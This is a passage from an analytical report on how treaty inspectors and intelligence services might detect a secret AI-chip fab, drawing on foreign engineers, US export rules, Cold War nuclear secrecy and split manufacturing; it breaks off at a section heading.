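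Inspectors would also need to know how few experts a secret fab could manage with, which nobody has measured. If a fab needs at least 20 and inspectors locate 98 per cent of the 2,000 people on the list, 40 are missing and the inspectors can't rule out a fab. If they locate 99.5 per cent, only 10 are missing and they can rule one out, unless it could manage with five experts who visited twice a month from their declared jobs. Twenty experts might be enough for 1,000 or 20,000 wafer starts a month, so inspectors could use this count to rule out a fab but not to work out the maximum output of one that existed.

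The list would need regular updating, because every declared advanced fab would be training more engineers. A chip company's co-founder told Yicai that newcomers take three to five years to become mature engineers. But 40 missing people is few enough for an intelligence service to look for each one, starting with their former colleagues.

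## What do foreign engineers working in a country's fabs see?

Some of a missing expert's former colleagues may be foreigners, who can go home and speak more freely than local staff. They can usually describe where a fab is, what machines it has and which generation of chips it makes. Few know its yield or its customers, and a careful state would try to keep foreigners out of a secret fab.

### The Germans who came back

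After the Second World War the Soviet Union took German scientists and technicians east to work on atomic energy, missiles and other military projects. It sent about 3,000 of them home between 1949 and 1958, according to *Britain's exploitation of Occupied Germany for scientific and technical intelligence*. British and American intelligence tracked the atomic specialists and encouraged them to defect on their return, an effort the British code-named Operation Dragon (Burr 2018, *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*).

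Intelligence officers learned a good deal from intercepted letters before anyone returned. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a formerly secret CIA article by Lowenhaupt, explains how British analysts located a group of radiation biologists whose letters were so heavily censored that they contained little except descriptions of the weather. The analysts compared the weather on about a dozen dates with weather charts of the whole country, and only one stretch of the Urals matched every time. One man had also described his train journey, so the analysts used timetables to place the group 20 to 30 miles from Kyshtym, near the reactor that had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb.

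The main group of scientists returned in the spring of 1955. East German officials had already interviewed 100 specialists in Sukhumi and Moscow and recorded their links with the West, according to the Wilson Center's *Report on the Specialists returning from the Soviet Union* (1954). Several group leaders, including the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, refused to defect, but many of their subordinates defected. Another leader, Nikolaus Riehl, defected as soon as he learned he could not keep the money from his Stalin Prize.

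The Soviet Union had kept the German scientists away from secret work for about two and a half years so that their knowledge would go out of date, but they still gave their interviewers a lot of technical detail. They also identified the plant that enriched uranium for Soviet bombs as Verkh Neyvinsk in the Urals. Returning prisoners of war had known it only as "Kefirstadt", after the favourite local drink. The plant had supplied uranium for a bomb test in 1951, so the identification came at least four years after production began. Lowenhaupt thought it was still valuable, because the CIA could not have understood its later spy-plane photographs of Soviet uranium plants without the Germans' help.

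The Germans knew much less about work that the Soviets did without them. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* describes parallel research groups, some mixed and some with only Soviet staff. The all-Soviet groups received the Germans' data but seldom shared their own. According to Burr, Germans at the Obninsk reactor institute worked on liquid-metal cooling and never learned the results.

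The gap was wider for missiles. David (2020), in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*, reports that Germans who returned from the Soviet Union named many Soviet missile scientists and located several installations, but that no missile the Germans had worked on entered service. The Soviets ran a separate programme that the Germans never saw. A state could do the same by letting foreign engineers improve the process at a declared fab, then passing their settings to a hidden one.

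### What each job shows

Foreign engineers in a country's fabs fall into two groups. Some work for the chipmaker, including the Taiwanese and South Korean engineers whose recruitment an earlier section described and a smaller number of Japanese and Americans. Others are field service engineers from toolmakers such as ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. What they see depends more on their job than on their nationality. The table is a rough guide to what they see in a fab that makes no special effort to hide things from its staff or visitors.

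| Job | Machines | Process generation | Output | Yield | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant manager | All | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yield engineer | Most, through their data | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Often only code names |
| Process engineer | Those in one area | Yes | Roughly | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Lithography service engineer | Own firm's, and others in view | Usually | Roughly | No | No |
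| Service engineer for inspection machines | Own firm's, and others in view | Usually | Roughly | Partly, from defect counts | No |

Field service engineers can estimate a fab's output because its machines record how many wafers they process. If a fab's only immersion lithography machine prints 60,000 layers a month and each wafer goes through it 60 times, the fab starts 1,000 wafers a month. If the engineer knows only that each wafer makes between 40 and 80 passes, the estimate ranges from 750 to 1,500 wafers. At the yields of 20 to 80 per cent used in the opening example, that is 9,000 to 72,000 working AI processors a month. A yield engineer could narrow that range considerably.

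An engineer's nationality matters more after they return home. An American or Dutch service engineer can describe a routine visit without admitting to a crime, but a South Korean who took Samsung's secrets to a Chinese employer risks prison by talking. A government that wants information from such people may have to offer them immunity.

### The October 2022 rule

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted what "US persons", who include American citizens and green-card holders, could do for advanced chip plants in China. They now needed a licence to supply or service equipment there, even if American export rules did not otherwise cover the equipment. ArentFox Schiff's *Prohibited US Person Activities* (2022) lists the kinds of plant affected:

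- logic chips of 16/14 nanometres or less, or with non-planar (fin-shaped or stacked) transistors;
- DRAM of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and drives, with 128 layers or more.

Within days, the toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research began withdrawing staff from Yangtze Memory (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same* (2022) reported that American toolmakers had pulled all their support staff from nearly every Chinese foundry they served, including SMIC and CXMT. *Tech war*, by Pan, Cao and Qu, described a withdrawal of American engineers only. If that is right, the toolmakers' Chinese employees may have stayed, but they live under Chinese law and would take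 a greater risk by talking to a foreign government.

ASML had not yet worked out which fabs the rule covered, so it told its American staff to stop serving any customer in China. Among Chinese companies, YMTC asked American citizens and green-card holders to leave, according to TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working*, and the toolmaker Naura told its American staff to stop research work, according to Fortune (2022). Evertiq cited a consultancy's account of resignations at CXMT and other firms. These reports don't give the total number who left. TechSpot adds that Washington later let some Americans stay in their jobs.

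The US Commerce Department relaxed the rule a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) exempted people working for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a company from China or another embargoed country held a majority stake. The bureau wanted to avoid discouraging allied companies from employing Americans. An American at ASML therefore no longer needed a personal licence to service a machine in China, although other rules still restricted the parts and software the engineer could bring. An American employed by SMIC still needed a licence and would probably not get one. The exemption therefore preserved the less useful sources of information, because the chipmaker's own employees are the most likely to know the yield.

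The current text of the rule, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also exempts American intelligence operations, so it would not stop an American agent from repairing a machine in an advanced Chinese fab. Chinese security officers can read this exemption, though it doesn't show that any such operation exists.

### Machines already in China

In 2026 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American officials struggle to check where chipmaking machines are after their sale. An official visit needs permission from the Chinese authorities and can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security personnel escort the officials. A service engineer who comes to repair a broken machine can see more, because the fab wants the visit and the engineer has to work on the machine.

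The Bureau of Industry and Security had made a similar point in 2023, in reply to a member of the public who worried that Chinese chipmakers might resell whole production lines to military manufacturers. The bureau said such transfers already required a licence, and added that toolmakers "typically have staff on-site" to help operate their equipment.

The committee was more concerned about the help those engineers provide. It cited a Financial Times report from December 2025 that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand components and on-site engineers from other firms. The upgrades were enough to sustain seven-nanometre production of phone and AI chips. The committee also noted that Huali, a Shanghai chipmaker, was preparing a seven-nanometre line and might have all the machines it needed before the United States and its allies agreed to restrict it. The committee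 recommended the MATCH Act, a bill that would make servicing controlled machines in China's advanced fabs an export violation, even if the original sale had been legal.

### Should foreign engineers leave?

Supporters of withdrawal can point to how much foreign specialists contribute. A senior YMTC engineer said that some of the departing Americans had been key to the company's advances in flash memory, according to Fudzilla's *Yangtze Memory Technologies forces US employees to leave*. The CIA estimated that the Germans had probably brought forward Soviet production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months, and said that they had freed Soviet scientists to concentrate on weapons. The West received most of the Germans' technical knowledge about nine years later. On this evidence, denying the Soviet Union their help would have been worth more than interviewing them afterwards. The Allies had tried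 to deny it that help by interning ten leading German scientists near London.

Engineers who have been withdrawn from a fab can also describe what they saw there. Even an old account, such as a list of machines from 2022, could help an analyst interpret a later report or photograph.

The argument for letting foreign engineers stay is that they keep learning about the fab. An engineer who visits every month can notice that a machine is gone, a new bay has opened or an old machine has better parts. The engineers' presence also keeps the fab dependent on foreign help, which a government can threaten to withdraw later. Once the fab has trained its own repair staff or found other contractors, its former suppliers lose both this information and their leverage. The upgrades to ASML's older machines suggest that Chinese fabs are already becoming independent, though they would probably have tried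 to do so anyway.

The better choice depends on whether there is an agreement. Without one, the United States mainly wants to slow Chinese production at fabs it already knows about, so losing some detail about SMIC is tolerable. Under an agreement that permitted some chip production, governments would care more about noticing a diverted machine, and regular foreign servicing of declared fabs would help. Toolmakers might object, because customers trust their engineers with commercial secrets and could expel engineers who seemed to be spying. Requiring toolmakers to record which machines they had serviced, and where, would put less of the risk on individual engineers.

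### Would a secret fab let them in?

A secret fab would have good reason to refuse visits from toolmakers. It might still employ foreigners whom it could prevent from leaving or talking, as the Soviet Union did with the Germans. It could also hire people who had learned the work abroad and returned home, like the Chinese-born ASML veterans in the Shenzhen lithography project.

The secret fab could send a faulty module to a declared plant and ask the toolmaker to fix it there. The toolmaker's engineer would not see the secret site, but might notice that the module's serial number matched no machine in the building. Orders for spare parts could give a similar but weak clue. If a declared plant with 20 lithography machines also ordered parts for one at the secret site, its orders would rise by about 5 per cent, which could easily be put down to ordinary wear.

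A secret fab could probably manage without toolmakers' support if it accepted more stoppages. Suppose its only lithography machine were down 10 per cent of the time with the toolmaker's help and 30 per cent without it. If that machine limited the whole line's output, losing the help would cut production from 1,000 wafers a month to about 780.

No visiting engineer would then see the fab, so a lack of reports from foreign engineers would be almost no evidence that it didn't exist. Foreign toolmakers might still know some of the people inside. The minimum crew estimated earlier includes 20 repair specialists as skilled as a toolmaker's own, and many of them would have trained at a toolmaker or taken its courses. The toolmaker would have their names and might know where they went next. If the fab used Chinese machines and repair staff trained by Chinese toolmakers, foreigners would not have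 access even to those records.

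## How did large secret programmes keep their workers quiet?

The American and Soviet bomb programmes each employed about half a million people, and very few of them told outsiders anything important. Most knew little worth telling. But a few well-placed insiders gave the Soviet Union the design of the American bomb, and the United States found nearly all of the secret Soviet nuclear cities within twenty years.

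### The Manhattan Project's half a million workers

The Manhattan Project had nearly 130,000 workers at its peak, but the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, or one American in 250. Construction crews lost an average of 20 per cent of their workers a month at Hanford in Washington State, where the project made plutonium, and 17 per cent at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where it enriched uranium. Unless many people were hired twice, at least 360,000 had left before the war ended, and the Army could not watch them all.

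The Manhattan Project relied on its workers knowing very little. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how the Army compartmentalised the work. Managers divided staff into small teams that were not to discuss each other's work. They split up blueprints, had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. A worker who left Oak Ridge could describe an enormous factory but usually couldn't say what it made.

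General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought these rules also made people work faster by keeping them to their own tasks. Many scientists disagreed. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that, without compartmentalisation, scientists would have discovered 18 months earlier that enough uranium-235 could be made for a bomb. Another physicist, Edward Condon, left the Los Alamos bomb laboratory in New Mexico after a month because he found the secrecy so depressing.

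The scientists at Los Alamos had to know what they were designing, so the Army isolated them. It fenced the laboratory and the town around it, and guards checked passes at every entrance. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, residents could leave the area only in emergencies until autumn 1944, and even then could not visit Santa Fe or Albuquerque. The rules seem to have been looser in practice. The post's commander wrote in March 1944 that many of his staff went into town for shopping and weekends.

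Censors at Los Alamos began reading all personal mail in December 1943. Residents handed in their letters unsealed and could not mention their colleagues' names or professions, the number of people on the site, or where in New Mexico they lived (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Mail Censorship*, 2018). The physicist Richard Feynman and his wife liked to exchange coded letters, and the censors eventually allowed this if she enclosed the key for them. Scientists were careless with documents, and night patrols confiscated about thirty a week.

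### Rumours, newspapers and reprimands

Press censorship was voluntary. In June 1943 the government asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium and several other materials. Groves had feared that the request would do more harm than good by telling every editor in the country which subject was sensitive. Newspapers near Oak Ridge and Hanford could still print harmless local stories, because complete silence about such large building sites would have looked strange.

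Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, thinks that the project owed some of its secrecy to luck. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* published a columnist's account of a guarded city at Los Alamos, which he had heard about on holiday. He named its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and repeated rumours of huge explosions. A local man had already told the site's commander that everyone in Santa Fe knew there was some sort of scientific project on the hill. Wellerstein reports that officials stopped *Time* magazine from following up the story. Groves considered having the columnist drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that the man was in his sixties. Germany and Japan apparently did nothing with the article.

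Security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). That is about one known case for every 330 people employed. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943 officers traced a series of sermons about uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Officers usually reprimanded employees who broke the rules and warned them that the Espionage Act might apply.

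The Manhattan Project's official history attributes its secrecy mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. Security officers could not explain to most workers why their silence mattered, so they asked the workers to trust that it did. Most members of Congress also took the project on trust. The War Department told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the bomb in February 1944, when it needed at least $600 million for the following year, and those leaders helped keep it secret from their colleagues.

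### The spies at Los Alamos

These methods worked much less well against the Soviet Union, which was then an American ally. In October 1942 a leading Communist on the West Coast advised a party member at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley to keep his job so he could learn about the secret work there. By February 1943 American counterintelligence knew that information from the laboratory was reaching the Soviets. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts where it could watch them.

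Security officers at Los Alamos read letters and monitored calls but caught no spies (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had come with the British team, gave the Soviets detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, who was 19 when he decided to spy, gave them data on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium until it explodes. Neither man knew about the other, so the Soviets could check one account against the other. The British arrested Fuchs in 1950, and the United States never charged Hall.

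Both men had clearance and needed the central facts for their work, so compartmentalisation could not have kept those facts from them. Appeals to patriotism could not have stopped them either, because both sympathised with the Soviet Union. A treaty partner looking for a secret fab would want to find people like these, especially two who had never met.

### Cities that were not on the map

The Soviet Union controlled its nuclear workers much more tightly. Between 1946 and 1957 it founded ten closed nuclear cities, mostly in the Urals and western Siberia. About 600,000 people lived or worked in them at the end of the Cold War, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Officials left the cities off maps, erased residents from the census and named each city after another town with a number added. The bomb laboratory at Sarov was first called Arzamas-60, but officials changed the number to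 16 because 60 was its distance in kilometres from Arzamas (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Soviet Closed Cities*, 2017).

The Soviet Union used prisoners for much of the construction of its secret nuclear sites. More than 20,000 of them were working in late 1947 at Ozersk, the site of the first Soviet plutonium plant. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, reports that the secret police avoided sending anyone who had less than three years left to serve. When the work was finished, the prisoners served the rest of their sentences in the remote camps of Vorkuta. On release they had to live in the far north or Central Asia, and the state let some of them return to central Russia only in 1955. Soldiers, the other large group of builders, signed 25-year secrecy pledges.

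Permanent staff in the Soviet Union's closed towns needed a recommendation from someone already in the programme and then had to pass a background check. They promised not to reveal even the names of nearby rivers and lakes, which could have helped an outsider find the town. Censors read their letters, and they could not make personal calls to the outside. At first they could leave only for work and, rarely, for medical treatment or a family emergency. Officials checked how long they stayed away and gave them a cover story for the journey (Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia*).

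Inside the plants, compartmentalisation was almost total. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the workshop that purified plutonium at Ozersk, recalled packing it into boxes without knowing how much each held. Even after he became the plant's chief engineer, only the director knew the production plans. He wrote that the work carried two risks, "losing health and losing freedom".

The state also made life in the closed city of Ozersk attractive. From the mid-1950s workers could take holidays elsewhere, but those who stayed in the city received a bonus of half a month's salary. Residents had better food, housing and health care than other Soviet citizens, and at one point they had between two and twenty times as many cars and appliances per person as the rest of the country. When the government asked residents in 1989 and 1999 whether to open the city, they voted to keep it closed.

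American intelligence still found most of these places, mainly with spy planes and satellites, but had much more difficulty learning what happened inside. In 1957 Novouralsk, the uranium site that returning German specialists had identified as Verkh Neyvinsk, opened a pilot plant for enriching uranium with centrifuges, a more efficient method than the one the Americans knew the Soviets were using. The full plant was running by 1964. In an estimate that year, American intelligence judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely.

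Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on Soviet centrifuges, went home and patented a design that the Soviets regarded as their own. They did not object, because a complaint would have revealed their secret interest in centrifuges.

The centrifuge plant opened four years after Stalin's death, when residents could already take holidays outside and were starting to receive passes for day trips. Keeping the secret by then therefore did not require terror on Stalin's scale, although people who remembered it may have stayed careful.

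### A plutonium plant inside a Chinese mountain

In 1966, China approved Project 816, an underground plutonium plant near Chongqing. About 60,000 soldiers worked on it over 18 years. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Baitao, removed it from maps and called the plant a chemical machinery factory (bne IntelliNews' *Project 816*).

China cancelled the project in 1984, before the plant had made any plutonium, and declassified it in 2002, according to the South China Morning Post. In The World of Chinese's *The Nuclear Secret Under Chongqing's Mountains*, a driver from the area said he knew nothing about it until then. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2010), a group of independent nuclear experts, knew of only two Chinese plutonium sites before this one opened to tourists in April 2010.

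It is impressive that so many builders kept the secret for so long, but there was less to hide than at a working plant, because this one never had a permanent operating crew or any output. The builders were also soldiers in a country that few people could leave, and foreign intelligence services may have known about the plant without saying so.

The table shows how long each government kept its secrets, and from whom.

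| Secret | Kept from | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the Manhattan Project | American public, Germany and Japan | About 3 years, until August 1945 |
| Purpose of the Manhattan Project | Soviet Union | Less than a year after the Army took over |
| Closed nuclear cities | Soviet public, officially | Up to 46 years, until 1992 |
| Sites that made Soviet bomb material | United States | At most 19 years; all identified by 1965 |
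| Soviet centrifuge plant | United States | At least 7 years |
| Project 816 | Chinese public | About 35 years, until 2002 |
| Project 816 | Independent foreign experts | About 43 years, until 2010 |

### What a secret fab could copy

The Manhattan Project prevented leaks by its workers mainly by keeping them ignorant of its purpose. Hundreds of thousands of people came and went without learning about the bomb. A state could also keep a fab's builders and guards ignorant with a cover story, such as that the fab makes car chips, but process engineers would be harder to deceive.

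Physical isolation mainly kept foreign spies away from Soviet workers. According to the KGB's own historians, its success in keeping agents out forced Western services to rely on diplomats, tourists and visiting scientists. A state could still close a town today, and Russia had 38 closed cities in 2019 (Siddiqi (2021), in *Atomized urbanism*). But a new closed town would attract attention in satellite images. Bukharin suspects that the CIA missed some Soviet weapons institutes and component factories in Moscow and other ordinary cities because nothing about them looked unusual. A fab would probably also be harder to spot in an industrial district, but its workers would go home every evening to their families and phones.

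Builders would be especially hard to isolate. If a small fab needed 1,000 of them for two years and they left at Oak Ridge's rate of 17 per cent a month, about 5,000 people would have worked on the site. Soldiers could put up the building, as they did in China, but the specialists who install the machines and pipes have careers at other plants and would take what they knew to their next job.

The state could buy some consent cheaply. An extra $100,000 a year for each of the 340 people in the minimum crew would cost $34 million, less than 1 per cent of the $4.5 billion of chips that the 1,000-wafer fab might make in a year. But Fuchs and Hall did not spy for money, so higher pay would probably not have stopped them. The engineers would be helping to break an agreement that their own government had signed, so loyalty would be harder to inspire than in 1943 unless the government could persuade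 them that the other side was cheating too.

Threats are most effective at keeping workers quiet when the workers can't leave. The Soviet Union could threaten its nuclear workers because they had nowhere else to go, but an experienced process engineer could find a job in several countries. To keep engineers from leaving, a state might confiscate their passports or make their families stay in the country. Some governments could do this easily, but it could deter the experts a new fab most needs to recruit.

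The Manhattan Project's control over suppliers and newspapers would be the hardest part to reproduce. The Army checked its contractors' recruitment, letters and the documents they filed to sell shares. A fab that buys chemicals or spare parts abroad depends on firms its government can't supervise in this way. Officials also couldn't stop a story like the one in the *Cleveland Press* from spreading once it was online, and a rival checking compliance with a treaty would be looking for such stories.

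The Manhattan Project also had to stay secret for only about three years. TSMC took about that long just to build its first Arizona fab and bring it into volume production, and a secret fab would then have to stay hidden for as long as it made chips.

### The cases that historians never see

A secret programme can look successful for decades because no one has found its leaks. Magazines celebrated the Manhattan Project's secrecy in 1945, when nobody outside Soviet intelligence knew what Fuchs had done. The Army's official history also concluded that counterintelligence had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information" (Federation of American Scientists). Hall's spying became public only in the 1990s, and historians identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, in 2019.

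Secrets that are still being kept bias the record the other way. Suppose that, of 100 secret projects, rivals exposed 40 while they were running, governments revealed 10 after they ended, and 50 are still unknown. Historians would know of 50 projects and find that rivals had exposed 80 per cent of them, although rivals had exposed only 40 per cent of all 100.

The famous cases are not typical of either the programmes that were exposed or those that stayed secret. Iraq's nuclear programme and Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons organisation, are well known because outsiders eventually learned so much about them. Governments choose which of their successes to reveal, and usually pick those that no longer matter. China could open Project 816 to tourists because it had abandoned the plant, which might still be secret if it had worked.

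One way to reduce this bias is to start from a complete list of sites, including any that outsiders missed. Russia has now acknowledged all ten Soviet nuclear cities. By Bukharin's account, American intelligence had correctly identified the main work of nine of them by 1965, and the CIA had its own name for the tenth, Snezhinsk. That is a high rate, but these were large cities built by one country and watched by a rival with spy planes and satellites. Much of the evidence came from aerial photographs, so we can't tell from this figure how often the workers alone would have given a city away.

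## Could a fab's own engineers be kept from knowing its purpose?

About half the crew of a small secret fab could probably do their jobs without learning what it made. Most of the engineers would work out that it made large, advanced processors, but a good cover story might keep them from realising that producing the chips broke an agreement.

### The Calutron Girls

The strongest precedent is Y-12, a uranium plant that the Manhattan Project ran at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It had 1,152 calutrons, machines that used magnets to separate uranium-235 from the heavier and much more common uranium-238. Scientists were scarce, so between 1943 and 1945 the Tennessee Eastman Company hired around 10,000 local women, later known as the Calutron Girls, to run the machines. Most had only a high-school education.

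Their training lasted three weeks. Each woman sat on a high stool for an eight-hour shift, watching gauges and turning knobs to keep the needles in range. The knobs had letters instead of names, and the operators learned which ones to turn up to get more "Product". If a needle would not settle, they called someone else. Managers replaced women who asked too many questions. The others learned the plant's purpose on 6 August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

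Ernest Lawrence, who invented the calutron, agreed to a week-long production race between his scientists and the women operating the machines. The women won because the scientists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials. But Lawrence's team had run each new unit to fix its faults before Tennessee Eastman took it over.

Some of the women guessed more than others. Wynona Butner, who had some training in chemistry, worked out with similarly trained colleagues that the Product came from near the bottom of the periodic table, where uranium is. Willie Baker heard someone let slip that they were building a bomb, but she had no idea what an atomic bomb was.

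### Who could work in ignorance?

A fab's technicians and control-room staff have the jobs most like those of the Calutron Girls. Software now monitors most of the gauges, and staff respond to alarms that need only give a machine number and a fault code. A technician can replace a pump without knowing which chip the machine is helping to make. But technicians take months to train, so a fab could not replace curious ones as easily as Oak Ridge did.

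Process and yield engineers work more like Lawrence's scientists. They have to investigate small fluctuations, and in a fab this work never ends because new defects keep appearing. They also know far more about chips than Butner knew about uranium. Everyone in the chip industry has heard of AI processors, whereas few people in 1943 had heard of an atomic bomb.

The table applies this comparison to the minimum crew of about 340 estimated earlier. The last column is a judgement about a fab whose managers try to hide the product.

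| Group | People | What they could probably work out |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, safety staff, facilities technicians | 41 | The building is a chip plant |
| Machine and process technicians, control room | 126 | Roughly how advanced and how busy it is |
| Process and equipment engineers, repair specialists | 92 | It makes large, advanced processors |
| Yield engineers, measurement and testing staff | 45 | The processors are probably for AI |
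| Managers, planners, buyers, computer staff | 35 | Anything from very little to everything |

### How a chip gives itself away

The size of each die is the easiest clue to a fab's purpose. A lithography machine prints one rectangle of at most about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. The largest AI processors nearly fill that rectangle, while several copies of a phone chip can fit inside it. Lithography engineers have to know this layout, and anyone who sees a finished wafer can tell 60 large dies from several hundred small ones. But processors for servers and network switches can also be very large.

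The number of wiring layers helps rule out other products. An advanced processor has a dozen or more above its transistors, many more than a memory chip. Engineers who deposit and polish those layers see the same wafers come back many times, so they would not believe they were making memory.

The circuit pattern reveals more about a chip's purpose. An AI processor contains many copies of the same circuits for multiplying matrices, surrounded by blocks of memory. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) explains that someone who knows chips can recognise regular structures such as memory from the lower layers alone.

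Mask staff are well placed to see these patterns. NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a paper from an American defence-industry association, follows a design through a fab. Staff first adjust the customer's file to correct for distortions in the light. A mask shop then converts the file into instructions for the machine that draws the masks, and inspectors photograph the finished masks with electron microscopes. Encryption protects the file only until the fab opens it, and the paper warns that someone could extract the design at any of these steps.

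Yield engineers need to know which part of a chip has failed. Managers could give them a map of the chip with the names of the blocks removed, but this would slow the search for defects, and the fab would make fewer working processors.

Testers could know less about a chip if designers built the tests into it and had it report only a pass or a fail. They would still notice that it used hundreds of watts, and they would need a rule for accepting partly damaged chips. A rule such as "accept the chip if 130 of its 144 blocks work" shows that the chip consists mainly of identical blocks, as an AI processor does.

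Packaging staff have the best evidence, because few products other than AI chips need several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Managers might claim that the chips were for self-driving cars, which also use advanced processors with circuits for multiplying matrices. But those processors normally use ordinary memory, so the claim would probably stop being believable once the chips reached packaging.

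### Smaller chips and stolen scrap

Designers could remove the die-size clue by dividing the processor into smaller chips and joining them during packaging. NDIA describes similar work by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which wanted to use commercial fabs while disguising what sensitive devices did.

This disguise could also increase output, because small chips have much better yields. At the higher defect rate used earlier, a wafer with room for 60 large processors would provide 12 that worked. The same wafer divided into about 480 small chips would provide roughly 390 good ones, enough for about 49 complete processors. The real gain would be smaller, because the connections between the chips take up space and some assemblies would fail. Even so, a secret fab would have good reasons to make small chips, and its process engineers would find them harder to distinguish from phone chips,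 although the packaging staff would still see the whole product.

A technician who knew nothing about AI could still steal a chip, and a foreign laboratory could identify it. According to NDIA, specialists can reconstruct a 14-nanometre design from one to five samples by removing the layers and photographing each one. At a yield of 20 per cent, a fab that started 1,000 wafers a month would have to destroy about 48,000 faulty large processors each month, and the technician could take one of those.

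### Knowing the product but not the breach

If an agreement banned all new AI chips, anyone who recognised the product would know that the fab was illegal. But some proposals would allow production to continue and have inspectors track the chips from the factory. A legal fab and a secret one could then make the same processor. They would differ only in whether the government had declared them, and few engineers see such declarations.

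Managers could tell the engineers that the fab was declared but that its location was confidential for national security. This would sound reasonable to people who had worked on military projects. Only the officials who prepared the declaration, the senior managers and perhaps some of the buyers would have to know that the fab had not been declared.

Engineers who had worked at a declared fab might become suspicious if no inspectors came to their new workplace and nobody registered outgoing chips. Their experience would not help them notice if a declared fab under-reported its output, because inspectors would come as usual and the engineers would not see the figures managers reported. A public list of declared fabs would let workers check whether their own workplace was declared. States might object to publishing one for security reasons, but the locations of most large commercial fabs are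 already public.

A false story would make deliberate whistleblowing less likely, because people who think their work is legal have nothing to report, but their knowledge would be just as useful to outsiders. For example, an engineer might tell a former colleague that he is making large five-nanometre chips in a certain town. An outside government that hears this and knows the town has no declared fab has a strong lead, even if the engineer never suspected a breach.

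### Splitting a chip between two plants

A state could go further and keep engineers at any one plant from seeing the whole chip. In split manufacturing, one plant makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and another adds the upper layers that connect everything. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property*, a 2019 overview of chip security, describes what engineers at the first plant see as a "sea of largely unconnected gates", where a gate is a small circuit that performs one logical operation. Engineers at the second plant see only wiring.

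American researchers developed the technique to let the government use foreign fabs without revealing its designs. Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities proposed it to DARPA in about 2006, and IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, later funded a programme. IARPA's *TIC Proposers Day* (2011) describes a plan for a leading foreign fab to use 15 to 25 masks and a secure American plant one to eight. The programme's notice in SAM Daily (2011), a bulletin of government contracts, set a goal of moving from 130 to 22 nanometres in five years.

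The method worked on test chips. One team started 130-nanometre chips at a GlobalFoundries plant in Singapore and finished them at an IBM plant in Burlington, Vermont. Perez and Pagliarini report almost no faults in such trials and a performance loss of about 5 per cent.

Researchers disagree about how well it hides a design. Design software puts connected gates close together to keep the wires short, so an attacker can guess the missing wires by joining each loose end to its nearest plausible partner. Perez and Pagliarini compare several attempts:

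- On a circuit with 6 gates, this kind of attack recovered every connection.
- On one with 3,513 gates, it recovered 94 per cent.
- On one with about 847,000 gates, the best version recovered only 5.5 per cent.

Another method produced a working equivalent of a circuit with about 94,000 gates, but the attacker needed a finished chip for comparison. Designers can also make guessing harder by moving more wires to the upper layers. In one test, this reduced the attack's success on the 3,513-gate circuit from 98 per cent to zero, but the circuit needed about 17 per cent more area and 9 per cent more power.

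An AI processor has billions of transistors, so the first plant's staff probably could not reconstruct its full design. But they would not need that to recognise an AI processor, because they would know the die size and process generation and could see the repeated blocks. Perez and Pagliarini raise the possibility that someone who had worked out one block could recognise its copies. They describe this question as unsettled, but it would matter more for an AI processor than for most chips.

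NDIA concluded in 2017 that the technique would not be a practical alternative to trusted fabs in the near future. Each pair of plants effectively creates a new manufacturing process, because their masks have to line up and their materials have to be compatible. The companies would also have to share some of their most sensitive information. In 2020, Perez and Pagliarini still saw no route to industrial use.

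A government could order two of its own fabs to cooperate, but it would still need a crew at the second plant. If that plant had 5 of the 12 machine areas in the minimum-crew estimate, with the same staffing, it would need about 75 people for those areas and 41 guards and facilities staff, which would add a third to the crew. The first plant could cut few staff because it would still need every type of machine. Its yield engineers also could not find out which chips worked until another site had finished them.

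### The NSA's own fab

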